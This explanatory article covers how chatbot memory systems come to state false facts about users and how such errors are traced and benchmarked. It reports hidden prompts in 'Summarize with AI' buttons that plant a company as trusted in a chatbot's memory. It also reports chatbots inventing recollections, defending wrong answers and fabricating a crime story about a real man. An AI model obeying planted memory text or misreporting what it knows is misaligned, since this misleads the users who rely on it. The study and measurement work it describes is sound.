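# When chatbots assert false facts about the user they are talking to

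## Where a chatbot's claims about its user come from

*Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, gives an illustrative example in which a user who is back home in California after a trip to Singapore asks for take-out that is still open tonight. ChatGPT gives the time in Singapore, a little after five on Sunday morning, and recommends all-night restaurants there. The mechanism behind the mistake is ordinary. ChatGPT had saved the user's earlier remark about being in Singapore, which was no longer true once the user went home.

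Some of the false statements chatbots make are about the user they are talking to, such as where the user lives, what they do for a living, whether they are married, or what they said last month. The user is usually the best judge of such a claim, but people forget what they typed eight months ago, and they may have no way to check a guess about their own health. A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a *hallucination*. The Singapore answer counts as one because it was false when ChatGPT gave it, even though nobody made anything up.

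A chatbot uses a language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. The model keeps no record of a conversation once it is over. Anything particular to one user has to reach it as text in the *context window*, which is all the text the model can take into account while it writes a reply. Other software fills that window, usually starting with a *system prompt* (instructions and background from the company, which the user does not normally see) and then adding the conversation so far. In products with a memory, the software also finds statements about the user from earlier conversations and adds them to the window, which is why the chatbot appears to remember the user.

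### Four sources

The most immediate source of a false claim about the user is the current conversation. For example, a user pastes in a friend's CV for comments, and three messages later the chatbot congratulates the user on the friend's promotion. The correct information was in the conversation, but the model attached it to the wrong person. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a survey of errors in systems that use language models to carry out tasks, describes a common division of hallucinations into *faithfulness* hallucinations, where the output departs from what the user put in, and *factuality* hallucinations, where the output conflicts with verifiable facts about the world. The CV mix-up is a faithfulness hallucination.

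Stored memory produced the Singapore answer. A *memory entry* is one statement about a user, such as "works as a nurse", that the system keeps outside the model and uses again in later conversations. A *user profile* is a running summary of the user that a model writes from past conversations or other data. Some products also search past conversations directly. The stored text can be wrong from the start or become outdated, and the model that reads it in a new conversation often has little to check it against.

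Chatbots also infer facts about users from indirect clues. An *inferred attribute* is a trait that the system guessed and the user never stated. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* announced a feature that lets the Gemini chatbot draw on a person's other Google data, and warned that hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course might lead Gemini to assume that the user loves golf. In the rest of the example, as MediaPost reported it, the user's son is the golfer and the parent has only come along. The photos and location are accurate, but the conclusion about the user is wrong. Google named changes in relationships, such as divorce, as another weak point.

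The last source is whatever the model learned in training or finds on the web. Most private people leave too little public text for a model to learn much about them. If a user has a public record, or shares a name with someone who does, the chatbot may mix facts about the two people. It needs the user's name to make that mistake, and it may well have it. According to OpenAI's help article *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can use the name on the account when it is relevant, if the user has chat history switched on as a source. Remembered details can also shape the wording of a web search, so a wrong one may affect the results.

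Training also explains why chatbots make claims that aren't based on any record. If a user asks what they said last spring about a sister's wedding, and the context window contains nothing about a wedding, the model can still write a fluent and specific answer because it was trained to produce likely text. This is *invented recall*, a claim to remember something from an earlier conversation when no stored record supports it.

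In practice the sources feed one another. Once the software saves the guess about golf, the guess sits in memory beside things that the user did say, and in the next conversation it may look just like them. *Provenance* would tell them apart: the record of where a memory entry came from, meaning who said it, when and in which words. Lin and colleagues give the general point a formal shape. They write a system's memory at the next step as

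$m_{t+1} = L_M(m_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$

where $m_t$ is the memory now, $a_t$ is the system's latest action, $o_{t+1}$ is what it observes afterwards, and $L_M$ is the rule that combines them. The old memory is an input to the new one, so an error in it can pass into every later version.

### One job title, from remark to answer

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot for help with a staff rota and mentions, "I'm acting ward manager until my colleague is back from leave in June." That sentence stays in the context window for the rest of the conversation, so the model can work from the nurse's own words.

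The next step is *extraction*, in which a system reads a conversation and decides which statements about the user to store. A careful entry would read "acting ward manager until June", while "is a ward manager" would omit that the job is temporary. Whether the software stores anything depends on the product. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, wrote entries only during the conversation and, by OpenAI's account, relied on strong cues such as an instruction to remember something. It might not have stored the nurse's aside. Newer systems pick up such asides without a request, so users have to repeat themselves less, but the software has more chances to make mistakes.

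The system then stores the statement, on its own or as part of a profile. To merge it into a profile, a model rewrites it again, perhaps as "an experienced hospital manager", which weakens the link to the original sentence.

In June, the entry needs *updating*, the step in which a system changes, replaces or deletes a memory entry after new information arrives. The nurse may supply that information by mentioning a return to ordinary shifts. If the nurse says nothing, the only new information is the date. OpenAI says its 2026 system can turn "You're going to Singapore in July" into "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reported that in OpenAI's internal tests, accuracy over time rose from 52.2% with the 2025 system to 75.1% with the 2026 system. But no system can remove the nurse's title on schedule if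 extraction left out the word "June".

When the nurse asks for a cover letter in September, the system selects stored entries and adds them to the model's input before it answers. This step is called *retrieval*. One method adds the same profile to every new conversation. Another looks for material relevant to the question. Google says Gemini analyses the prompt to determine whether saved information or past chats would help, and Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* describes a model that runs searches itself, for instance through recent emails for details of a trip. A search can miss the newer of two entries or return an irrelevant one.

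The letter opens with "As a ward manager", and the model may add "with several years of experience in the role", a claim that isn't in any entry. If the nurse leaves the claim in, it becomes part of a past conversation, and the next round of extraction can pick it up.

### The hidden summary of 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's past chats as well as on the list of saved entries. A month later Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, described the effect in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (2025). Willison had uploaded a photo of a dog and asked ChatGPT to dress it in a pelican costume. The picture came back with a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the Californian town where Willison was based. When Willison asked about the sign, ChatGPT cited the photo's setting and earlier mentions of the town. Willison also had to restart a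 test of whether a model could work out where a photo was taken, after realising that it could get the town from earlier chats.

An investigation by Johann Rehberger suggested that ChatGPT kept a detailed summary of old conversations, updated it often and inserted it into the context at the start of each new chat. Willison had first assumed that ChatGPT was searching the conversations themselves. Users could browse and delete the older saved entries, but not this summary. To read it, Willison used a prompt that other people were sharing, which asked ChatGPT to print everything under four headings.

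The long result covered the user's programming interests and cooking, and described the user as an "avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans". Many items included a range of months, which showed roughly where the information came from, but not the user's words. A section of usage data listed the user's country and warned that it might be wrong if the user had a VPN (a service that disguises a connection's location). It also said the user had been active on two days "in the last 1 day", which cannot be literally true.

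The printout was the model's own reproduction of its context, so it is better evidence that the summary existed than of its exact wording. Willison did live near the pelicans and thought the summary showed fairly good judgement. He objected mainly to the loss of control, because a remark from one conversation could now affect any other without the user seeing it happen. A false statement in the summary would have carried over to other conversations in the same way.

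OpenAI has since changed much of this. In August 2025 it introduced project-only memory, which keeps a project's conversations separate from the rest, as Willison had asked. In June 2026 it moved ChatGPT to a memory that updates itself in the background and gave users a page summarizing that memory. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, users can type a change into a box on that page or highlight a passage and correct it. ChatGPT may also list sources below an answer that used personal context.

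OpenAI describes the summary page as a high-level view that may omit details, and warns that the list of sources may leave out some of what shaped a response. The system may therefore still hold a false claim about a user even if the user can't find it in the summary.

Some users preferred the old list. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user described using saved entries as "a lightweight configuration layer". A summary that rewrites itself is a poor substitute for that. OpenAI lets some users switch back to the list.

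### What the assistants keep in late 2026

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude now all carry information from one conversation to the next, in different forms. The comparison below covers personal accounts and draws on OpenAI's help article, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, and, for Gemini, Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* and help page on connected apps.

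| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the system keeps or uses** | A broad summary that updates itself, or the older list of separate entries; also past chats, files and connected apps | Separate entries by topic; searchable past chats on paid plans | Past chats; entries that the user saves; connected Google apps |
| **Default** | Probably on | On, except for sensitive topics | Past chats on; connected apps off until the user opts in |
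| **What the user can see** | The summary or list, and some of the sources behind an answer | Every topic in full, and links to the past chats behind an answer | Past chats and saved entries |
| **What the user can change** | Correct the summary, edit or delete entries, delete chats | Edit or delete any topic, in settings or by asking in a chat | Edit or delete saved entries, delete chats, disconnect apps |
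| **What can survive when the user deletes a chat** | A saved entry that came from it | Entries that came from it | The same fact in a connected app |

The table includes "probably" because OpenAI's help article lists the switches but not their defaults for a personal account. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings longer term memory feature to free ChatGPT users* reported that the April 2025 feature excluded people who had already opted out of memory, which implies that everyone else had it on. Willison also left it on to stay close to the default settings. Both sources are from 2025.

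Claude's memory design changed during 2026. When Anthropic extended memory to all users in March, Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory. Here’s how to use it* described it as a running summary. The summary refreshed every 24 hours and dropped the contents of any conversation the user deleted. The newer system saves topics during the conversation. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user who corrects a company's old name in one short file, after which every later conversation gets the name right. But an entry now remains when the user deletes the conversation it came from, so the user has to delete the entry as well.

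By default, Claude's memory also leaves out health, religion, politics and similar topics. It never stores criminal history or immigration status, even if the user asks it to. If the exclusion works as Anthropic describes, a false claim that the user has a criminal conviction must come from one of the other sources.

Gemini's connected apps make a wrong fact harder to remove. The user has to delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app, because Gemini can get it again from either one. If the user corrects the original email or photo instead, the change may take days to reach Gemini. In March 2026, Google offered connected apps only to adult subscribers in the United States. Google's help index also lists a memory summary for Gemini that users can view and manage.

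Users can also move stored claims between companies' chatbots. To import memories into Gemini, a user pastes a prompt supplied by Google into the old chatbot, then pastes the resulting summary into Gemini. Anthropic has an experimental import feature too. If the old assistant had recorded the nurse as a ward manager, the new one starts with the same mistake. The pasted summary does not include the conversation about the rota, though Google offers a separate import for the full chat history.

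## Finding out where a false claim came from

When a chatbot wrongly calls a user a ward manager, the wording of the reply doesn't show whether the claim came from a stored entry, an uploaded document, a web page or a guess. The user can often find the source by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the claim comes back. The order of the steps matters because some of them alter the evidence.

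### The procedure

A user can start by saving the exact text of the conversation, up to and including the false claim. A screenshot of the answer alone omits the earlier messages, which the model also had in its context window. A useful record also includes the date, the model's name, and whether memory and web search were on. In ChatGPT, the list of sources below an answer needs its own screenshot, because OpenAI leaves it out of conversations shared by link. All of this is best done before correcting the chatbot, since a correction may change the stored memory entry. The user can then read the conversation from the top. If the false claim is a garbled version of something in it, the search may end there.

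The next place to check is what the system has stored, which in ChatGPT means the memory summary or saved entries, past chats, files, connected apps and *custom instructions*, the standing guidance a user writes for it. People forget what they have written. *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a research tool that left out useful preprints for months because of one line in a memory file. Illingworth had written the line the year before and found it only by reading the file. An entry may also come from a stranger. *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) reports that Microsoft researchers found companies hiding prompts in "Summarize with AI" buttons. The prompts told the chatbot to remember the company as a trusted source.

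If the claim is in memory, the user still has to find out how it got there. The nurse from the earlier example could search past chats for "ward manager" and find the remark about acting in the job until June. Since that remark was correct, the error would have occurred during extraction. A copy of the account's data can help too. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 80 people requested copies of their ChatGPT data under European data protection law and donated them. The files linked each saved entry to the message that had triggered it. A summary is harder to trace, and it can omit details, so a claim missing from the summary may still have come from memory.

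The user can then repeat the question word for word while removing their data in stages. In ChatGPT, a temporary chat set to "Unpersonalized" uses no existing memories or custom instructions, and it creates no new memories, so the test won't alter the stored record. The user has to choose that setting before the chat begins. The next stage is a fresh account, first with web search on and then, if the product allows it, with search off. Each attempt should be a new conversation, because otherwise the model may copy its previous answer.

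Each test needs more than one repeat because answers vary. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist, gave ChatGPT a large amount of personal health data and asked it to grade his heart health. In the account published by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the grade moved between F and B when he repeated the question, and ChatGPT kept losing track of his age and gender between conversations. Cult of Mac reported that OpenAI could not reproduce such large swings.

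Suppose a false claim turns up in one answer out of five. The chance that $n$ separate attempts all miss it is $0.8^n$, which is 33% for five attempts and 11% for ten. A couple of clean answers therefore say little about the source. With enough attempts, the pattern points in one of these directions:

| Where the claim appears | Likely source | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| In normal chats, but not in unpersonalised ones | Memory, past chats, custom instructions or connected apps | Which of them, and whether the stored text is wrong or the model misread it |
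| In unpersonalised chats, but not in a fresh account | Something else tied to the account | What that is, and whether the difference is just chance |
| In a fresh account, but only with web search on | A web page | Whether the page is wrong, is about someone else, or was misread |
| In a fresh account with search off | The model's training, or a guess from the wording of the question | Whether the training data contained the claim |
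| In none of the repeats | The original conversation | Whether the answer is just rare, or the company has changed the model |

A wrong location needs extra care. If the user tests both accounts on the same connection, a mistake about where that connection is may appear in both.

It is worth asking the chatbot where it got the claim only after the steps above. The model writes its explanation the same way it wrote the claim, by continuing the preceding text. It normally has no log of how it arrived at the claim, so it can give a plausible reason that is unrelated to the real one. In an early example from The Scholarly Kitchen (2023), a user asked ChatGPT how it came to cite a study that did not exist. ChatGPT said its training data stopped in 2021, which can't explain why it invented a study, though it might explain why a model misses a recent one.

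Some explanations turn out to be right. The hidden summary that Willison printed had an entry placing the user in Half Moon Bay, which supports ChatGPT's explanation of the sign in the dog picture. The summary is the evidence, and the explanation was useful because it gave Willison something to look for. An explanation that includes a date, a file name or the title of an old chat is useful in the same way, because the user can open the record and check.

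A chatbot's persistence in a claim is not evidence that the claim is true. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a viral video in which ChatGPT miscounts the letter "e" in a word and then defends its answer. An apology is not evidence that the claim was false either, because a model may agree with a user who is wrong.

Finally, an investigator can search the web and newspaper archives for a namesake, using the user's name together with the details in the claim. Finding someone who matches both is strong evidence of a mix-up. The search should also include the user's own published work. Microsoft's Copilot presented Martin Bernklau, a court reporter, as the perpetrator of crimes he had only reported on, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*.

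### What each kind of error looks like

When a model misreads the current conversation, as in the CV mix-up, the pieces of the false claim are all in that conversation. The model may only have missed a "not". The claim usually disappears in a new conversation, unless the system has already saved it. Models misread connected data in a similar way. In *Building Personal Intelligence*, Google warns that Gemini may mistake a mother for a grandmother when an email is ambiguous, or treat an upcoming application deadline as past.

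An outdated entry was once true, and the user can often say when it stopped being true. Sometimes the system has a record of one event but not of what happened next. In Google's example, a reader buys a book and returns it the next day, and Gemini finds the order but not the return, so it recommends the sequel.

A claim that fits a relative, a friend or a fictional character suggests that the system has stored a fact about someone else as the user's. Google describes a user who buys heavy metal concert tickets for a brother's birthday and then gets suggestions for similar concerts. Shared household accounts cause the same problem, and role-play may too. In an OpenAI forum thread, *GPT referenced information from a completely separate conversation history*, one user described deliberately confusing ChatGPT by posing as "bob". ChatGPT later called the user Bob in a separate chat. Another member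 suspected the memory feature, and the user could easily check this by looking for the name among the saved entries.

Guesses stated as fact tend to go one step beyond something the user did. One participant in the study by Dash and colleagues asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." That is probably true, but the user might have been choosing music for a friend. Fowler (2025) reported in a Washington Post column that Meta AI treated Miranda Bogen, who studies AI personalisation at the Center for Democracy & Technology, as a parent after she mentioned baby bottles to it. One can test for a guess by looking for a sentence in which the user states the fact. If there is only a request or a purchase, the system has inferred the rest.

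Dash and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to compare 2,050 entries ChatGPT had saved with what the users had written. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported or contradicted. An entry rated unsupported can still be true. In one case, ChatGPT saved a user's name after the user uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter. The name may well have been in the file, which GPT-4o did not see. A user tracing a claim therefore needs to check uploaded files as well as messages. Users may also not recognise an entry, because in 96% of cases the researchers found no request to remember anything.

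Chatbots often base invented memories on hints in the question. If a user asks what they decided about the Lisbon trip in March, the question already contains a place, a month and the existence of a decision, so the model only has to fill in the rest. The best check is to find the old conversation and compare its wording with the chatbot's claim. It also helps to ask, as a control, about a conversation that never took place. If the chatbot claims to remember it, its other recollections shouldn't be relied on without a record to support them. A model may also make the opposite mistake and deny having access to past chats when the software has placed material from them in its context window.

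If a chatbot has confused the user with someone else, the details fit together because they belong to a real person, and the user can find someone who matches the employer, city and dates. If the chatbot has instead made up facts about a little-known name, the answer may still read like a short news item or encyclopedia entry, but searches find no matching person or events, and the details may change from one attempt to the next.

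### The case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen

In August 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT, "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder a third, and was serving a 21-year sentence. None of this had happened, but Holmen does have three sons, and his home town is Trondheim, where ChatGPT set the story. The age gap between the two boys in the story was also close to the real one, according to noyb (2025), a European digital rights group that filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority.

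noyb published a screenshot of the answer, but not the whole conversation. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that Holmen had made several searches that day, including one for his brother's name, and that noyb conceded these could have influenced the answer. According to The Decoder, he asked about his brother in the same chat. If Holmen had mentioned Trondheim or his three sons in an earlier message, that would explain how ChatGPT got those details right.

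noyb says that ChatGPT's memory was off. In August 2024 that memory was still just the list of saved entries, so switching it off should rule out stored data. That would not remove earlier messages in the same conversation. The web is an unlikely source, because OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT only after Holmen asked his question.

noyb's most important claim is that it got the same false response from other accounts. If so, the story did not depend on Holmen's earlier messages or anything else in his account, and must have come from the model itself. But noyb has shown no evidence of these responses. To judge the claim, an outsider would need to know how often the testers tried, what they typed and which details came back. A response from a fresh account that again mentioned Trondheim and three sons would be much stronger evidence than one that only invented another crime.

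The Decoder tried to reproduce the story with ChatGPT, Mistral, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude, and failed. This is weak evidence against noyb's claim, because OpenAI had changed the model and added web search by the time of the complaint, and the other four chatbots did not produce the original answer. Testing therefore has to happen quickly, while the same model is still available.

noyb searched newspaper archives and found no murder case linked to Holmen's name. That counts against a mix-up with a namesake. It doesn't exclude the possibility that the model borrowed parts of a real crime committed by someone with a different name, because a search for "Holmen" would not find it.

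The best remaining explanation for the murder story is that ChatGPT fabricated it about a little-known name. A news report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre mentions a gap in ChatGPT's data before it could search the web. The wording of the question may also have contributed. People mostly write "Who is this person?" above descriptions of someone notable, so a model with almost no data on Holmen could still continue with a typical news biography. The reply began by calling him a Norwegian who "gained attention due to a tragic event", which could describe thousands of people.

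noyb also told the BBC that the searches that day had produced "multiple different stories that were all incorrect". Varying stories suggest that the model was improvising. They are harder to square with a single false story learned in training, or with the claim that other accounts gave the same response.

The correct details are harder to explain. They could have come from Holmen's earlier messages, from traces of his family in the training data, or from chance. Chance is more plausible than it first appears, because Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities and a model writing about a Norwegian would pick it fairly often. An invented story that happens to match someone's life is also far more likely to reach a journalist than one that gets everything wrong. Even so, getting the town, the number of sons and their age gap right would be quite a coincidence.

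The full conversation would show whether Holmen had supplied the details himself. To find out whether they came from training data or chance, someone would have to ask the August 2024 model the question many times without other context and search its training data for the family. Only OpenAI can do both. noyb says OpenAI sent Holmen a template reply and does not answer requests for access to such data.

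ChatGPT stopped producing the story once it began searching the web for people's names, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), though noyb fears the false data may still be in the model. If the model generated the story in response to the prompt, there may never have been a stored statement to delete.

### Reports from other users

Fowler's 2025 test of Meta AI is one of the few other cases where both the conversation and the stored record are available. He chatted with it about sensitive topics as an experiment, then opened the memory file, which listed natural fertility techniques, divorce, child custody, a payday loan and tax evasion laws among his interests. Because Fowler knew why he had asked each question, he could trace the error to extraction, when the system turned his test questions into facts about him.

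A 2026 case is closer to invented recall. Paul Hebert spent three hours using ChatGPT to organise documents for a legal case and got back a chart with three rows. He asked for the rest, and ChatGPT offered to move it to another conversation. When he challenged this, ChatGPT still said it had the data, but when he asked where, it said it didn't know what he was talking about. Brinsa retells the case in *ChatGPT Lost the Data and Kept the User*, based on Hebert's account to Fort Worth Weekly. The contradictory replies can't show whether ChatGPT ever had the data. Hebert could have tested the claim by asking for one specific row and comparing it with his documents.

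Forum posts give more examples, but readers usually have to take the user's word for the settings and the history. In *Memory/Context Corruption & Contradiction in ChatGPT (GPT-4.5)*, a user asked for the first bullet point under a heading in an old chat. ChatGPT answered "Each chat is isolated." When the user pressed it, ChatGPT replied that it had made this up from clues such as the chat's title and topic. The post doesn't say what the old chat contained, so readers can't confirm that ChatGPT invented the answer. The reply is only the model's own explanation, and the model also wrote the bug report, including its diagnosis of "cross-contamination of memories". The text of the old chat would have been better evidence than the reply or the report.

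Another user suspected a leak between models. In the Hacker News thread *GPT-4o quoted deleted GPT-5 content*, amageingrace described typing a unique phrase into GPT-5, deleting the chat, and then getting the phrase back from GPT-4o. The first reply said where to find the "Reference chat history" setting. amageingrace answered that the two models should have separate memories, but didn't report repeating the test with that setting off. A unique phrase is a good test because a model is very unlikely to guess it. Getting the phrase back shows that information carried over, but not how.

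Someone else in the thread was using ChatGPT to help with a difficult medical problem. ChatGPT kept returning to a condition that early lab tests had suggested but later tests had ruled out. Deleting old chats, starting new ones and changing the patient's name didn't help, but using a private chat did. If the account is accurate, it suggests that the false claim came from memory or chat history, and that deleting chats may not be enough to test for either.

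### Why there are so few documented cases

Most of the evidence is in private conversations. A user who wants to prove that a chatbot got their health or marriage wrong may have to publish the true facts along with the false ones, and many people will reasonably prefer not to. The company has the logs, but outsiders can't inspect them. To study real memory entries, Dash and colleagues had to recruit people willing to hand over their chat histories.

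No one routinely reports these errors either. OpenAI used its status page to follow an incident in which users' memories went missing, but the page covers service failures, not false statements in one person's chat. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on Holmen, *ChatGPT Generates Defamatory Falsehoods Leading to GDPR Violations* (2025), draws on news coverage, so an error that no journalist hears about is unlikely to appear in the monitor. The known cases therefore overrepresent shocking claims and users who write about technology for a living. They are evidence that these errors happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

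## Measuring how often memory systems get users wrong

To estimate how often a memory system gets users wrong, researchers need conversations in which they already know the truth about the user. Most build a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test material with an answer key, by writing conversations for invented people. The memory system processes the conversations, and a second language model, the *judge*, compares the results with the key.

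### Why the final answer is not enough

Most memory benchmarks test a chatbot with questions after the conversations end and count the correct answers. Suppose a nurse tells a chatbot that they are ward manager until June and later mentions being back on ordinary shifts, but the chatbot still calls them a ward manager in September. The memory system may have left out "until June" when it extracted the fact, failed to update the entry after the nurse returned to ordinary shifts, or retrieved the older of two entries. The model may also have misread a correct entry. Each fault needs a different fix, but the benchmark records the same wrong answer for all of them. It also misses false entries that no question covers.

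*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released in November 2025 and revised in January 2026, scores the steps separately. The paper describes the whole process as

$\hat{M} = U(E(D)), \qquad \hat{y} = A(R(\hat{M}, q), q)$

where $D$ is the dialogue, $E$ is extraction, $U$ is updating and $\hat{M}$ is the memory that results. When a question $q$ arrives, $R$ retrieves entries from that memory and the model $A$ writes the answer $\hat{y}$. The usual test checks only $\hat{y}$. HaluMem also has answer keys for $E$ and $U$. It has no separate score for $R$, so a failed search counts against the answer.

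### How HaluMem works

Chen and colleagues gave each of 20 simulated users a profile, a career with promotions and illnesses, and tastes that changed over the years. They then used language models to turn these life stories into chats with an assistant. The main version of the resulting dataset, HaluMem-Medium, has about 30,000 exchanges, 3,467 questions and 14,948 *memory points*, each a short statement about a user. Of the memory points, 3,122 are changes to something the user said earlier.

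The benchmark also contains 2,648 false details that the assistant mentions and the user never confirms. One of the paper's examples shows one way invented recall can get into memory. The assistant says it remembers that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive. The user thanks it and talks about Linda and Joseph, but the memory system stores Mark.

The system receives the conversations in order, and the test checks its memory after each one. For extraction, the judge gives every stored entry a score $s_j$ of 1, 0.5 or 0, and the average is the memory accuracy:

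$\text{memory accuracy} = \dfrac{\sum_j s_j}{N_{\text{extract}}}$

where $N_{\text{extract}}$ is the number of entries the system stored. A separate score, recall, is the share of the facts in the key that the system managed to store. For the planted details, the measure is

$\text{false memory resistance} = \dfrac{N_{\text{miss}}}{N_D}$

where $N_D$ is the number of planted details and $N_{\text{miss}}$ is the number that the system ignored, so a higher score is better.

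For updating, the judge sorts every change the system should have made into one of three groups. Each rate is that group's share of the total, $N_{\text{target}}$:

$\text{correct} = \dfrac{N_{\text{correct}}}{N_{\text{target}}}, \qquad \text{hallucinated} = \dfrac{N_{\text{wrong}}}{N_{\text{target}}}, \qquad \text{omitted} = \dfrac{N_{\text{missed}}}{N_{\text{target}}}$

The answers to the 3,467 questions get the same three labels. An answer counts as hallucinated if it contains wrong or made-up information, and as omitted if the system fails to answer because the memory is missing.

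### What HaluMem found

Chen and colleagues tested six memory systems that developers can add to a chatbot, two of them versions of Mem0. These are the results on HaluMem-Medium, in per cent:

| System | Facts recalled | Extraction accuracy | Planted details ignored | Updates correct | Updates omitted | Answers hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1 | 59.6 | 44.9 | 62.1 | 37.5 | 15.2 |
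| Mem0 | 42.9 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 25.5 | 74.0 | 19.2 |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3 | 61.9 | 55.7 | 24.5 | 75.2 | 19.3 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 | 60.8 | 51.8 | 16.4 | 82.5 | 22.2 |
| Memobase | 14.6 | 32.3 | 80.8 | 5.2 | 94.3 | 30.0 |
| Zep | n/a | n/a | n/a | 47.3 | 52.3 | 21.9 |

Zep has no extraction scores because the researchers found no way to list all the entries it had stored from one conversation. Every other system scored below 62% on extraction accuracy.

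MemOS recalled 74% of the facts but ignored only 45% of the planted details and stored the rest. Memobase ignored 81% but recalled just 15% of the facts. A system that stored nothing would ignore every planted detail, so resistance has to be judged together with recall. On HaluMem-Long, which pads each user's history with unrelated questions and answers, Mem0's resistance rose to 88%, but its recall fell to 3%.

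The score gives partial credit, so an accuracy of 60% does not mean that 40% of the entries were false. If a fifth of the entries were fully right and the rest half right, the average would be 60% even though no entry was completely wrong. The paper's other figures allow a closer estimate for MemOS. It stored 71,793 entries, and the 45,190 that matched something in the key averaged 86%. If each percentage is an average over individual entries, the remaining 26,603 must have averaged only about 14%, so at least 70% of those got no credit. Between 27% and 40% of all MemOS entries therefore scored zero. The judge rejected these entries, but they may not all be false statements about the user.

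Systems made between 5% and 62% of the updates correctly. They omitted nearly all the rest and hallucinated at most 1.2%. Chen and colleagues warn against reading the low hallucination rate as a strength, since a system can't wrongly revise a fact it never stored. The omission rate doesn't distinguish between cases where the old fact is in memory and cases where the system never stored it. In the first case, the chatbot may go on repeating the old fact, as with the nurse's job title. In the second, it may have nothing false to repeat.

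The systems hallucinated between 15% and 30% of their answers. Users would see a different rate in ordinary conversation, because nearly half of the questions either ask about something the user never mentioned or contain a false premise. The systems still did better on these questions than on ones that required combining several facts or finding the latest version of a fact.

### How far the results carry

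The users are simulated, and real people are probably messier, since they paste in other people's documents, joke, and share accounts. GPT-4o both wrote and judged the answers, so it may have accepted the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. Eight human annotators checked 700 of the conversations and found that 95.7% of the labels they rated were correct. This is good evidence that the labels are reliable, but it doesn't test GPT-4o's judging.

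Several of the paper's authors work at MemTensor, the company behind MemOS, which came first in recall, updating and answering. But the paper also reports that MemOS resisted planted details poorly, and the data and code are public, so others can repeat the tests.

HaluMem did not test ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and its figures may be a poor guide to them. Dash and colleagues found that only 4% of the real ChatGPT memory entries they studied were unsupported or contradicted. The two studies used different scoring rules, so the gap between their results isn't a fair comparison of the products. But ChatGPT's memory at the time was also far more selective, which gave it fewer chances to save something false. Even in conversations where it saved something, it saved about one entry for every eleven user messages, whereas MemOS saved more than two for every exchange in HaluMem-Medium.

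### HaluMem scores in 2026

Later systems have much better extraction scores. *MemReader* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026), also from MemTensor, describes small models trained to select what to store. On HaluMem-Medium, they reached 91% to 96% extraction accuracy and made 83% to 95% of updates correctly. But they ignored only 18% to 34% of the planted details and hallucinated about 28% of their answers, nearly twice MemOS's rate in the original test.

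The new models' low resistance scores are most likely a weakness, although the paper's results table labels lower resistance as better. The table's figures for the older systems come from HaluMem, where higher is better, and the new models' scores fit the earlier pattern in which systems that store more overall also store more of the planted details.

These results complicate one of HaluMem's main conclusions, that errors in extraction and updating carry through to the answers, because better extraction did not produce better answers. Kang and colleagues suggest that retrieval and the answering model matter too. They used GPT-4.1-mini to write and judge the answers, so part of the difference from the original test may be unrelated to memory.

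*Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) provides better evidence for the link by comparing stored entries with the answers that depend on them. The system failed questions 24% of the time when it had recorded the relevant facts badly, and 2% when it had recorded them cleanly. This is a correlation, and some facts may be harder both to store and to use, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

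A system called MOSAIC has the lowest rate of hallucinated answers among these HaluMem-Medium results, at 10%. *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that it recalled 84% of the facts and ignored 70% of the planted details, so good recall doesn't always require poor resistance to planted details. Its extraction accuracy was 72%, and it made 56% of updates correctly, fewer than MemOS. With the longer histories of HaluMem-Long, its extraction accuracy fell to 37%, and the share of planted details it ignored fell to 36%.

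Zhao and colleagues copied the older systems' scores from the HaluMem paper and ran MOSAIC on a newer model, Qwen3.5-Plus, so the improvement may come partly from the model. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) reports weaker results for another new system, with 57% recall, 47% of updates correct and 49% omitted.

### Can a chatbot admit it was never told?

If a user asks for the name of a sister they have never mentioned, the chatbot should say it doesn't know. A benchmark that asks only about things the user has mentioned can't test this, and a system that always guesses may score well on it.

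*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests five abilities, including *abstention*, which means declining to answer a question that rests on something the user never said. Each of its 500 questions comes with its own chat history, in which the user reveals facts in passing, for instance by asking about car insurance after buying a car. To test abstention, the researchers changed a detail in 30 of the questions so that they no longer match what the user said.

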